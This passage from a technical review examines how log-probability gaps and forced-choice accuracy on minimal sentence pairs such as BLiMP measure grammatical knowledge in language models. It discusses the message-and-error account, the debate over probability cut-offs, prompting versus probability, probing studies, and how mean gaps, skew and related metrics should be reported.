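Here *M*₁ stands for all the messages, including *m*, whose grammatical form is one error away from *u*. If *m* is the only plausible one, the ratio is 1 and the extra term disappears. Hu and colleagues assume only that the ratio is roughly the same from pair to pair. That is one of six assumptions, and each has cases that strain it:

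| Assumption | A case that strains it |
|---|---|
| Each message has one grammatical form | Two wordings that mean the same and that nobody chooses between for a reason |
| Most messages come out without an error | A form that grammar books reject but most people write |
| The error rate varies little between messages | Messages that need clauses nested three deep |
| A grammatical sentence is not a likely slip for a far more common message | A rare sentence one word away from a stock phrase |
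| Messages several errors away contribute almost nothing | An extremely common phrase two errors away |
| The messages around *u* are about as probable, relative to *m*, in every pair | *The moon emerge*, discussed below |

The argument also requires the model to have learned at least roughly how probable strings are in real text. Hu and colleagues considered this reasonable for moderately sized transformers trained on internet-scale text, but it is not reasonable for a very early checkpoint, which may have learned little beyond which words are common. A small gap at that stage could mean either that the model has not learned the rule or that it predicts text too poorly for the effect of the rest of the sentence to cancel out.

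### One word apart, but a different message

When the two sentences express different messages, the message terms no longer cancel:

$$D\approx\log P(m_g)-\log P(m_u)+\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

With the invented figures above, the ungrammatical sentence would be the more probable one if its message were more than 2,000 times as probable as the grammatical sentence's message. Hu and colleagues give the example of *Cordelia went to the store herself* and *He went to the store herself*. The second is ungrammatical, but people write about an unnamed *he* far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. A model that gave the second sentence a higher probability might still have learned which subjects *herself* can refer to.

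Their main example shows that the problem can arise even when only one word changes. Combining *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges* gives eight strings, of which three are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. On average, GPT-2 gave these three a higher probability than the other five. But it gave the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* a higher probability than the grammatical *The moons emerge*.

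The two strings differ by a single letter, and Hu and colleagues count them among the seven minimal pairs in the set. However, *The moon emerge* is also one error away from *The moon emerges*, which is probably what its writer meant, since the Earth has one moon. In the formula, *M*₁ contains a message much more probable than *m*, and the extra term more than makes up for the low probability of the error. The fairer comparison is between *The moon emerge* and *The moon emerges*. For agreement, this is a reason to prefer pairs that change only the verb, since changing the noun also changes how many things the sentence is about.

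### What the 280,000 pairs show

If the message largely determines the probability of both sentences in a pair, those two probabilities should rise and fall together. Hu and colleagues tested this on English pairs from BLiMP, SyntaxGym and SCaMP (which has a plausible and an implausible half) and on Chinese pairs from two similar benchmarks. They scored the English pairs with GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the Chinese pairs with Chinese-trained models from the same two families. The two probabilities had a strong positive correlation in every case. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, as estimated by a separate program.

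This is a fairly undemanding test, because two sentences that share most of their words would have similar probabilities even in a model that had learned no grammar. The result still rules out the idea that a model treats all ungrammatical strings as equally improbable, and it confirms that the message has a large effect on probability that researchers need to cancel out.

Comparing log-probabilities with human ratings is more informative about grammar. People rate a sentence partly on whether its message is plausible and partly on how well the words express it. In a matched pair, plausibility should cancel for people just as it does for the model, so the difference in ratings and the difference in log-probability should both reflect the penalty for the error and correlate across pairs. They can correlate only if some errors carry a larger penalty than others, because if ε and *K* were the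 same for every error, every matched pair would have the same difference.

Only about 2,100 of the pairs had suitable ratings: 1,883 English ones based on examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and 213 from a Chinese syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues adjusted for how each person used the scale and dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. One such pair combined a sentence about falling apples with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. In both languages, the remaining pairs with larger differences in log-probability tended to have larger differences in ratings.

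The account also implies that this relation should weaken as the two meanings diverge. It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs covered a narrower range of distances, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the program for measuring meaning worked less well in Chinese. The small sample may be enough to explain the result, because Hu and colleagues divided the pairs into ten groups by distance, leaving at most about 21 pairs for each Chinese correlation.

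An earlier study, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024), found a strong relation on a smaller set of sentences. It correlated how much more surprising each sentence was to the model than its matched partner with the share of people who had judged the sentence grammatical. The correlations were −0.74 and −0.67 for two OpenAI models, negative because people accepted the less surprising sentences more often. They are strong partly because the study mixed grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and any measure that distinguished the two would correlate with acceptance. The later study is more informative on this point because it takes every difference in the same direction, from the grammatical sentence to the ungrammatical one, and compares their sizes.

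These correlations are the best evidence that the size of the gap is meaningful, and not only its direction. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly argues that grammaticality may not come in degrees for a single sentence, but the strength of a preference within a pair can reveal graded knowledge that matches human judgements.

### Why no cut-off works

No level of probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and critics regard this as a serious problem for the method.

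The dispute grew out of *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), which asked three models whether English sentences were grammatically correct and did not use probabilities. The models did little better than chance, tended to answer yes, and changed their answers when asked again. In response, Hu and colleagues (2024) paired each of the 80 test sentences with one that had the same words except for the grammatical feature at issue, and compared the probabilities of the two. Accuracy was at or near 100% for everything except sentences with centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, and people had scored only 47.1% on those.

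Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al.*, objected that this changed the question. People had judged one sentence at a time, but the models were now given matched pairs. They argued that whether a sentence breaks a rule is not a matter of degree and can be settled without a second sentence. In a related article that Hu and colleagues quote, they add that if models need such comparisons, this "already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans". They also pointed out that no person had done the models' task, so the results could not show that the models were human-like.

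They then reasoned that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, and they looked for it in the same data. But the two distributions overlapped heavily, and even the best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. Asking the models directly had given 59% and 56%.

The message-and-error account offers an explanation, which three invented pairs can illustrate:

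| Message | Log-probability of the grammatical sentence | Log-probability of the ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −20 | −24 |
| Unusual | −40 | −44 |
| Bizarre | −60 | −64 |

The model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in every pair, so its forced-choice accuracy is 100%. Yet no probability cut-off classifies more than four of the six sentences correctly, because adding an error to an ordinary sentence lowers the probability less than changing from an ordinary message to an unusual one.

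Researchers often measure this kind of separation with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The table gives nine possible pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the grammatical one scores higher in six of them, so the AUC is 0.67.

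The same reasoning applies to large collections. Suppose that every error lowers a sentence's log-probability by 7.6, as before, and that the log-probabilities of messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The grammatical sentence would be more probable in every matched pair, but the AUC would be only 0.61. Halving that standard deviation would raise the AUC to 0.70.

Hu and colleagues pooled English sentences from several datasets and tested how well five scores separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. The scores included total log-probability, average log-probability per token, and versions that correct for word frequency. The average per token and SLOR, one of the frequency-corrected scores, did best, but no score had an AUC above 0.75, and all five left a large overlap. On matched pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher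 probability about 80% of the time. Both figures are the share of comparisons in which the grammatical sentence scores higher, so they are on the same scale. Matching helps less than one might expect from the theory, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of sentences.

This answers the claim that a method based on probability must be able to produce a cut-off. But we would also expect overlap from a model that had learned no grammar, so the overlap alone supports neither side. The reply also doesn't show that models can reject a single sentence the way people do.

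Hu and colleagues argue that a test should suit whatever is being tested, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This is a good reason to use probabilities to find out what a model has learned, but a weaker reason to call the result human-like, as the 2024 study did. To support that claim, people and models should do the same task. BLiMP's designers collected human data for such a comparison by having native speakers choose between the sentences in a sample of its pairs.

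More recent work suggests that models may carry information about the grammaticality of single sentences that their output probabilities obscure. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that learn to read a property from the numbers inside a model, to recognise grammaticality. The probes predicted it better than sentence probability did, and they separated BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences fairly well without comparing them in pairs. Their scores correlated only moderately with log-probability, so the probes were not simply measuring probability.

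*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which a probe is trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would then do no better than chance on new sentences. Even a probe that passed would not show that the model itself uses the information, because the probe learns from labelled examples that the model never saw.

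Researchers also disagree about whether grammaticality is all-or-nothing, as Leivada and colleagues assume. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that a theory could treat it as a matter of degree, like acceptability, and that probability-based measures might then predict the degree. The evidence is modest for unmatched sentences. In one study the paper describes, the best network's scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.53, and only after researchers had converted its log-probabilities with a special scoring function.

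### Likely and correct

A model could pass every pair test and still have no notion of grammar. Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, has argued that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models (quoted by Hu and colleagues). In slides from January 2026, Katzir (2026) still lists "correctness vs. likelihood" as one of two architectural considerations about such models, along with the difference between competence (what speakers know) and performance (what they manage to do at a given moment).

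*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) gives two examples of the difference between probability and grammaticality. After *John would like to eat a freshly made*, the word *splat* is grammatical but very unlikely. After *The keys to the cabinet*, the word *is* is likely but ungrammatical. People make this agreement mistake when distracted or hurried, but less often when they have more time. Lan and colleagues argue that distraction and haste can't explain why a model finds *is* more probable than *are*, because the model's preference reflects what it has learned.

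They nevertheless use minimal pairs. They reason that, in well-chosen cases, the grammatical continuation should also be far more probable on any sensible notion of probability, so a model that has learned the pattern should show a large difference. In their own tests, however, they counted even a slight preference as a success, so that a failure would be more convincing.

One test used *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon*. Adding *you* after *annoy* makes it ungrammatical, because *who* has to correspond to an empty place in both halves. Lan and colleagues tested seven models trained on between 8.6 million and 402 billion tokens, and all of them gave the ungrammatical version a higher probability. Across thousands of variations, GPT-3 scored highest, with 71.6% on this construction and 40.9% on a related one. All seven models are several years old, so these scores don't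 show how well current models would do.

This pair is poorly matched by the standard of the message-and-error account. It compares *you* with *soon* after *annoy*, and *you* is the more common continuation whatever the rest of the sentence looks like. Lan and colleagues anticipated this problem and added versions of the sentences without the question word, to measure how strongly each model preferred a continuation like *you* in general. Allowing for that preference did not reveal any knowledge of the pattern.

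They wanted to learn about the text more than about the models. If a model with no built-in grammar picks up a pattern from text, then a better learner probably could too, and people might not need to be born knowing it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) also uses models as stand-ins for theories of how people learn. Neither use requires the model to represent grammaticality.

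Hu and colleagues accept that probability and grammaticality are different properties, and Lan and colleagues accept that a carefully chosen pair of sentences can be informative. They disagree about what a model has learned when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the formal account, the message and any errors come from the people who wrote the text. A model could reproduce the resulting probabilities without itself separating message from error, and the derivation does not address Katzir's objection about this.

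The derivation shows that a model which predicts text accurately will usually prefer the grammatical sentence, but not that a model with this preference has learned the rule. A model that has learned only which words tend to follow *author* would also assign a higher probability to *The author laughs* than to *The author laugh*. A positive gap shows that the model is sensitive to the contrast in those sentences. To conclude that it has learned a rule, a researcher also has to rule out simpler patterns that would produce the same preference.

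### Asking the model instead

Probability depends on much besides grammar, but Hu and Levy (2023) concluded that asking models about sentences directly underestimates what they have learned. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, they compared the two approaches using sentence pairs made from SyntaxGym. In one condition they checked which sentence the model found more probable. In another they asked whether each was "a good sentence of English" and compared the probabilities of *Yes* and *No*. To answer a question like this, a model has to understand it and know how to respond. A model that had never come across the word *grammatical* could therefore fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, even if it had learned just as much about sentence structure as a model that succeeds.

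Better models narrowed the difference. In Hu and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the human participants when given the same question with the same two possible answers. Leivada and colleagues disputed how the study coded the replies. The models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, but the study had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer.

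The most detailed recent comparison is *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026). The researchers tested 19 openly available models with up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. They scored each model by total log-probability and by asking it which sentence in a pair, labelled A or B, follows the norms of standard Ukrainian. They asked every question twice, with the sentences swapped, and recorded how often the model picked the same sentence both times. A model answering at random would do so about half the time.

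The average was 24%, and the figure was below 5% for ten of the 19 models. Those models nearly always gave the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for. Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to respond to requests, made the difference. No model without it reached 20%, even at 12 billion parameters.

The study treated the comparison as meaningful only for models with consistency above 60%, and only four qualified. For three of them, the two methods did not differ reliably. The fourth, a small version of Google's Gemma 3, did better on probability, getting 10.4% of pairs right only by that method and 6.9% only when asked. A fifth model, just short of the cut-off, did better when asked, scoring 98.6% against 88.6% by probability. Asking therefore does not always underestimate the knowledge of grammar in models that can follow the question.

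Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the inconsistent models' answers reflect position and not grammar, but their own scoring suggests that the answers can reflect both. They averaged each model's preference over the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter. A model that always answered A but was slightly more confident when A was the correct sentence would still score well. This probably explains how the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, without instruction tuning, scored 84.6% when asked to choose between the sentences, even though its answers were consistent on only 19% of pairs. Comparing the probabilities it assigned to the sentences gave a lower score, 80.1%.

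This matters for studies of training because checkpoints saved during pretraining have not had instruction tuning. A single answer from such a checkpoint provides almost no information in this format. Averaging the answers over both orders recovers some, but usually less than probability does. Nine of the ten least consistent models scored higher by probability.

In the same study, the models usually assigned lower probability to the correct sentence when it required the special form Ukrainian uses for addressing someone, as when *Oleh* becomes *Olezhe*. On average, they preferred the correct form in only 15.3% of pairs, compared with 95.1% for subject–verb agreement. This was partly because the correct forms were about half a token longer on average. Dividing log-probability by the number of tokens raised the average to 32.3%, still well below chance. A 12-billion-parameter model with additional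 training on Ukrainian text scored 56% by total log-probability and 95% per token.

The two sentences in each of these pairs have the same message, so mismatched messages are not the problem. More likely, the models had seen too little Ukrainian that uses the correct form. Similarly, the models handled most expressions borrowed from Russian well but failed on a few where Ukrainians commonly write the form that usage guides reject. The message-and-error account assumes that errors are rarer than correct forms. When a grammar book calls the more common form an error, a model can have a negative gap because it has learned how people write.

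### Looking for syntax inside the model

If a positive gap comes from knowledge of sentence structure, we might expect models with a clearer internal record of that structure to do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to use the numbers a model computes for each word to recover the sentence's grammatical tree, which records which word depends on which. Then they checked whether the probes' accuracy predicted the models' accuracy on BLiMP.

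Across BLiMP as a whole, the most standard of their three probes accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, a relation weak enough to be due to chance. When they looked at each grammatical phenomenon separately, they found a reliable relation only for anaphor agreement, which concerns words such as *himself*, and they suspect that this relation is spurious. A control probe, designed to pick up word meanings and ignore syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, although there is no obvious reason why it should.

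Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether, in individual sentences from four difficult paradigms, the probe had found the connection that should matter most, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of the four paradigms, for most models, the probe's success or failure on that link matched the model's success or failure on the pair only 40–60% of the time.

The models may still have learned syntax, because the study's probes could only find trees that were stored in a simple form and drawn according to linguists' conventions. A model might represent the same information differently. The study also didn't alter anything inside the models to test whether their choices would change. It does show that a readable grammatical tree inside a model is a poor guide to whether the model will prefer the grammatical sentence. Researchers who want to know when that preference develops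 have to measure it directly at each checkpoint.

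## What does the size of the gap add to forced-choice accuracy?

At every checkpoint, a BLiMP paradigm yields 1,000 gaps, one for each pair, and a researcher has to condense them into something that fits on a graph. Forced-choice accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so a pair at +0.01 counts as much as a pair at +3, whereas the mean gap also depends on the sizes. For *M* pairs with gaps *G*₁ to *G*ₘ, accuracy is

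$$A=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[G_j>0]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the gap is positive and 0 otherwise.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, draws the same distinction for any collection of pairs in which one option is preferred. Accuracy estimates the probability that a model ranks a randomly drawn pair correctly, and the mean margin estimates the average difference between the two scores. If the score is log-probability per token, the margin is the log-perplexity gap. Li stresses that both quantities depend on the scoring rule and the set of pairs as well as the model.

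### When the gaps follow a bell curve

If the gaps in a paradigm are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, accuracy follows from the ratio of the two:

$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

Here Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Mean gap | Standard deviation | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
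| 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 99.9% |

With the standard deviation fixed at 1, raising the mean gap from 0 to 1 adds 34 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds 14 more, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 2. If the standard deviation doubles along with the mean, accuracy doesn't change.

The spread depends partly on how well the pairs match. For total log-probabilities, the variance of the difference is

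$$s^2=\sigma_g^2+\sigma_u^2-2\rho\,\sigma_g\sigma_u$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the grammatical or ungrammatical scores and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose that both standard deviations are 20 and that errors lower the log-probability by 7.6 on average, as in the earlier example. A correlation of 0.99 gives an accuracy of 99.6%, but a correlation of 0.95 gives only 89%. Since Hu and colleagues found weaker correlations for pairs that differed more in meaning, a poorly matched paradigm can have lower accuracy even if the model penalises its errors just as heavily.

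### Changes that accuracy misses

Once a model gets nearly every pair right, its accuracy can't rise much further. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, its mean could rise from 3 to 5 while accuracy rose only from 99.9% to 100%. Accuracy would change just as little if the mean fell from 5 to 3, so it would give someone monitoring a long training run little warning that a preference was weakening.

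When accuracy is near chance, the mean gap has a smaller advantage. For 1,000 independent pairs whose gaps have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected accuracy is 52.8%. Its standard error is 1.6 points, so a researcher couldn't confidently tell it from guessing. The mean gap has a standard error of 0.03, which puts it just over two standard errors above zero. For small, normally distributed gaps, accuracy needs about 57% more pairs to detect the same shift. But a few very large gaps make the mean noisier, and accuracy can then be the more sensitive measure.

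The mean gap has a much larger advantage if a paradigm contains two opposing groups of pairs. Imagine an early checkpoint that favours singular verbs whatever the subject is. Half of the pairs have singular subjects and gaps around +0.5, while the other half have plural subjects and gaps around −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half. As the model learns agreement, every gap rises by the same amount:

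| Rise in every gap | Mean gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 99.9% |

The model improves steadily, but accuracy barely changes at first and then rises by 34 points in one step. The mean gap shows the improvement from the start. Separate results for singular and plural subjects would be even better because they would also show the bias towards singular verbs.

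A similar effect was central to an earlier dispute about "emergent abilities", which researchers had reported appearing suddenly as models grew larger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of measure. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

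More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two measures. One required an exact match with the target text. The other gave a point only if the correct option had the highest probability, which with two options is forced-choice accuracy. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks with a continuous measure, the Brier score. With two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's probability.

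They compared models of different sizes, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoints of one model. A jump in accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned a rule suddenly unless the gap also changes abruptly. Small test sets can also hide gradual improvement, because accuracy moves in steps of 5 points on a test of 20 pairs, compared with 0.1 points on a test of 1,000. When the researchers generated more arithmetic questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be above chance.

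### Growth without better grammar

The mean gap can also rise because the model is becoming more confident in general. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore the difference between their raw scores.

If further training doubled every raw score, the ranking of the tokens wouldn't change, but the differences between their scores would double. In the earlier example, *laughs* would go from ten times as probable as *laugh* after *The author* to a hundred times as probable, and the gap would rise from 0.77 to 1.54. If the same thing happened across a whole paradigm, the mean and standard deviation of the gaps would both double, but accuracy wouldn't change.

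Some growth of this kind is almost certain early in training, because the gaps start close to zero. Dividing the mean gap by the standard deviation of the gaps removes the effect of uniform scaling. If this ratio rises, the mean gap is growing faster than the variation between pairs. The ratio isn't a pure measure of grammar, though, because a model that learns a rule for common verbs before rare ones may temporarily have a larger spread of gaps.

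Two models in Li's results had nearly the same accuracy but different margins. Li scored eight versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse reply. The base model with 7 billion parameters ranked 72.6% of pairs correctly, with a mean margin of 0.20 per token. An instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters ranked 72.3% correctly, with a mean margin of 0.27. The 95% intervals for the margins didn't overlap. General confidence could explain the smaller model's larger average margin, but so could a small number of very large margins.

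### A few large gaps

Suppose that 90 pairs out of 100 have a gap of +0.2 and the other 10 have a gap of −3. Accuracy is 90%, but the mean gap is

$$\bar G=\frac{90\times 0.2+10\times(-3)}{100}=-0.12$$

The model assigns lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence in nine pairs out of ten, but the mean gap is in the wrong direction. The standard deviation is 0.96, and a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would predict an accuracy of 45%, half the actual 90%.

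More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the negative mean gap and the mostly correct preferences. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, most preferences would still be correct, and the 95% interval for the mean would run from about −0.18 to −0.06. The median gap, +0.2, describes a typical pair better than the mean does. A researcher should look at the ten pairs with large negative gaps, which might share a rare verb or contain a stock phrase.

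Skew can also make the mean gap positive when the model assigns higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence in most pairs. If 60 of 100 pairs had a gap of −0.1 and the other 40 had a gap of +1, accuracy would be 40%, but the mean gap would be +0.34. Extreme pairs have even more influence on the summed perplexities that Manna and colleagues use.

Li warns that margins based on log-probability may have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than in a bell curve. Rare tokens, differences in length and very improbable strings can produce these extreme values. Li suggests limiting them, using averages that resist outliers, calculating bootstrap intervals (by resampling the pairs many times) or reporting the whole distribution.

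The problem seems substantial on RewardBench. For the instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, the width of the bootstrap interval implies that the margins have a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they were normally distributed around their mean of 0.27, accuracy would be about 60%, but it was 72.3%. The problem may be smaller for minimal pairs, because their sentences share most of their words, whereas two replies to a prompt can be entirely different. But a researcher should check the distribution before using the bell-curve formula.

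Accuracy is also easier to estimate because each pair can contribute only 0 or 1. Using a general bound called Hoeffding's inequality, Li calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence. With BLiMP's 1,000 pairs, the margin is 4.3 points. A similar guarantee for the mean gap requires a known range, and the number of pairs needed grows with the square of that range. To estimate the mean to within 0.1, 738 pairs are enough if all gaps lie within a range of 2, but about 6,640 are needed if the range is 6. These are worst-case figures, and real samples usually give more precise estimates. BLiMP's pairs also aren't fully independent, since they come from the same templates and vocabulary.

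### Evidence from model development

People who train language models also have to choose between accuracy and continuous measures. They often train small models on several collections of text, test them, and use the best collection for a large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 25 collections and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. In about 80% of comparisons, the better of two collections for models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, was also the better one for the largest size, judged by accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

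They then scored the small models in five ways:

| Metric | What it averages over the questions | Result with small models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Prob | Probability of the correct answer | At least as good as any other metric at most small sizes |
| Total Prob | Sum of the probabilities of all the answers offered | At least as good as any other metric at most small sizes |
| Margin | Probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one | Similar to Accuracy |
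| Norm Correct Prob | The correct answer's share of the probability of all the answers offered | Similar to Accuracy |
| Accuracy | Whether the correct answer has the highest probability | Baseline |

Correct Prob and Total Prob had an advantage on five of the ten benchmarks, and all five metrics performed about equally well on the others. The advantage disappeared as the models approached the target size, where Accuracy, Margin and Norm Correct Prob tended to overtake the other two. In a separate test, switching from Accuracy to Correct Prob raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from a trivial level to about 80%, but brought no improvement on two mathematics benchmarks.

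Continuity alone can't explain these results, because Margin and Norm Correct Prob are continuous too. The metrics that helped don't penalise a model for giving probability to wrong answers. Total Prob can therefore be good for choosing training text but useless for testing grammar. On a minimal pair, it would add the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so it would rise as the model became familiar with their vocabulary, even if it learned nothing about the rule.

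Margin is the metric most like the gap, but it subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. If two sentences have probabilities of one in a billion and one in ten billion, the probabilities differ by almost nothing, but their natural logarithms differ by 2.30. An average of probability differences therefore depends mostly on the most probable sentences. *DataDecide* gives a reason not to assume that the gap will beat accuracy, but it didn't test the gap.

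Norm Correct Prob offers a compromise between using only signs and letting sizes grow without limit. For two options and total log-probabilities, it is

$$\frac{P(g)}{P(g)+P(u)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

where *D* is the total log-probability difference. Putting the gap in place of *D* gives a similar score between 0 and 1. In the example with 90 small positive gaps and 10 large negative ones, the small gaps each give 0.55 and the large ones 0.05, for an average of 0.50. The outliers count for less than in the mean gap, but they still pull the result down to neutral.

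Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied what makes a benchmark useful for such decisions. They defined signal as how far apart different models score and noise as how much one model's score varies between its last checkpoints. They replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, the negative base-2 log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. This improved decisions based on models with 150 million parameters on 90% of benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the share of correct decisions rose from 74.3% to 95.3%. The change also reduced the error in predicting a much larger model's score on 73.3% of benchmarks.

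Bits per byte measures only the correct answer, so its equivalent on BLiMP would be the log perplexity of the grammatical sentences. If the perplexity of both sentences in a pair fell from 100 to 50, bits per byte would improve, but the gap would stay at zero. The improvement in *Signal and Noise* therefore supports using continuous scores to measure general progress, but it is little evidence about scores that compare two sentences.

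Comparing a correct answer's probability with those of wrong answers can weaken its correlation with training compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions across five families of models, including intermediate checkpoints. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong ones, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting this relative probability to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

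They attribute the loss to the wrong answers, whose probabilities also change during training and don't always change in step with that of the correct answer. The gap has the same weakness because it also depends on the ungrammatical sentence. But comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair removes the shared effects of topic and vocabulary. A smoother curve for the grammatical sentence alone would be easier to predict but less informative about grammar.

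None of these three studies used grammatical minimal pairs. *DataDecide* and *Signal and Noise* covered general question answering, programming and mathematics. The closest benchmark in either was WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two nouns fits a blank, but both choices are grammatical and differ in meaning.

### Sizes in a grammatical benchmark

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) reports both accuracy and the size of the gap, which it measures as the mean difference in total log-probability and calls certainty. The benchmark contains 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement between subjects and verbs or participles.

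The study then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effects of several factors at once, to explain why the difference was larger for some pairs than for others. The size of the difference is particularly useful here when a model makes few errors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 99% in English, so accuracy alone would leave only about one failure per hundred pairs to explain.

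The difference was smaller when the grammatical sentence had a high perplexity, when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one, and when a misleading noun stood between subject and verb. Agreement in person (*I am*, *you are*) produced larger differences than agreement in number or gender. Surprisingly, a longer distance between subject and verb didn't reduce the difference.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* describes some of these effects as making a correct judgement less likely, but the regression doesn't show that directly. If a factor lowers a pair's difference from 8 to 5, the judgement is still correct. Whether the factor causes errors on other pairs depends on how many have differences close to zero. Running the same analysis on accuracy would test this.

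### What to report

For each paradigm and checkpoint, researchers should report accuracy, the mean and median gap, and a measure of spread. The examples above show why no single number is enough:

| Invented case | Accuracy | Mean gap | Median gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 84% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same model, twice as confident | 84% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
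| Bias towards singular verbs, with some learning | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| A few large negative gaps | 90% | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

A histogram is even better at checkpoints where the numbers conflict. In the singular-verb case, it would have two separate peaks, with the median in the empty space between them.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* also reports the AUC on minimal-pair benchmarks, describing it as more granular than accuracy. But like accuracy, the AUC depends only on which sentence in each comparison scores higher, so it can't replace the size of the gap. It also brings back the differences in topic and vocabulary that pairing removes.

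Intervals should reflect uncertainty from both the choice of pairs and the training run, and the two can differ in size. *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) compares methods of dividing text into tokens. One method trailed another on BLiMP by 4.0 points in models with 85 million parameters and by 2.9 points in models with 996 million, a narrowing of 1.1 points. Resampling the pairs gave an interval of 0.8 to 1.4 points for that change, but the paper notes that this doesn't account for differences between training runs. Across the three runs per condition, the change had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which would give a conventional 95% interval of about −0.1 to 2.3 points. The narrowing looks clear for the particular models tested, but three runs aren't enough to rule out chance differences in training as the cause.

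## How do word frequency and meaning distort the gap?

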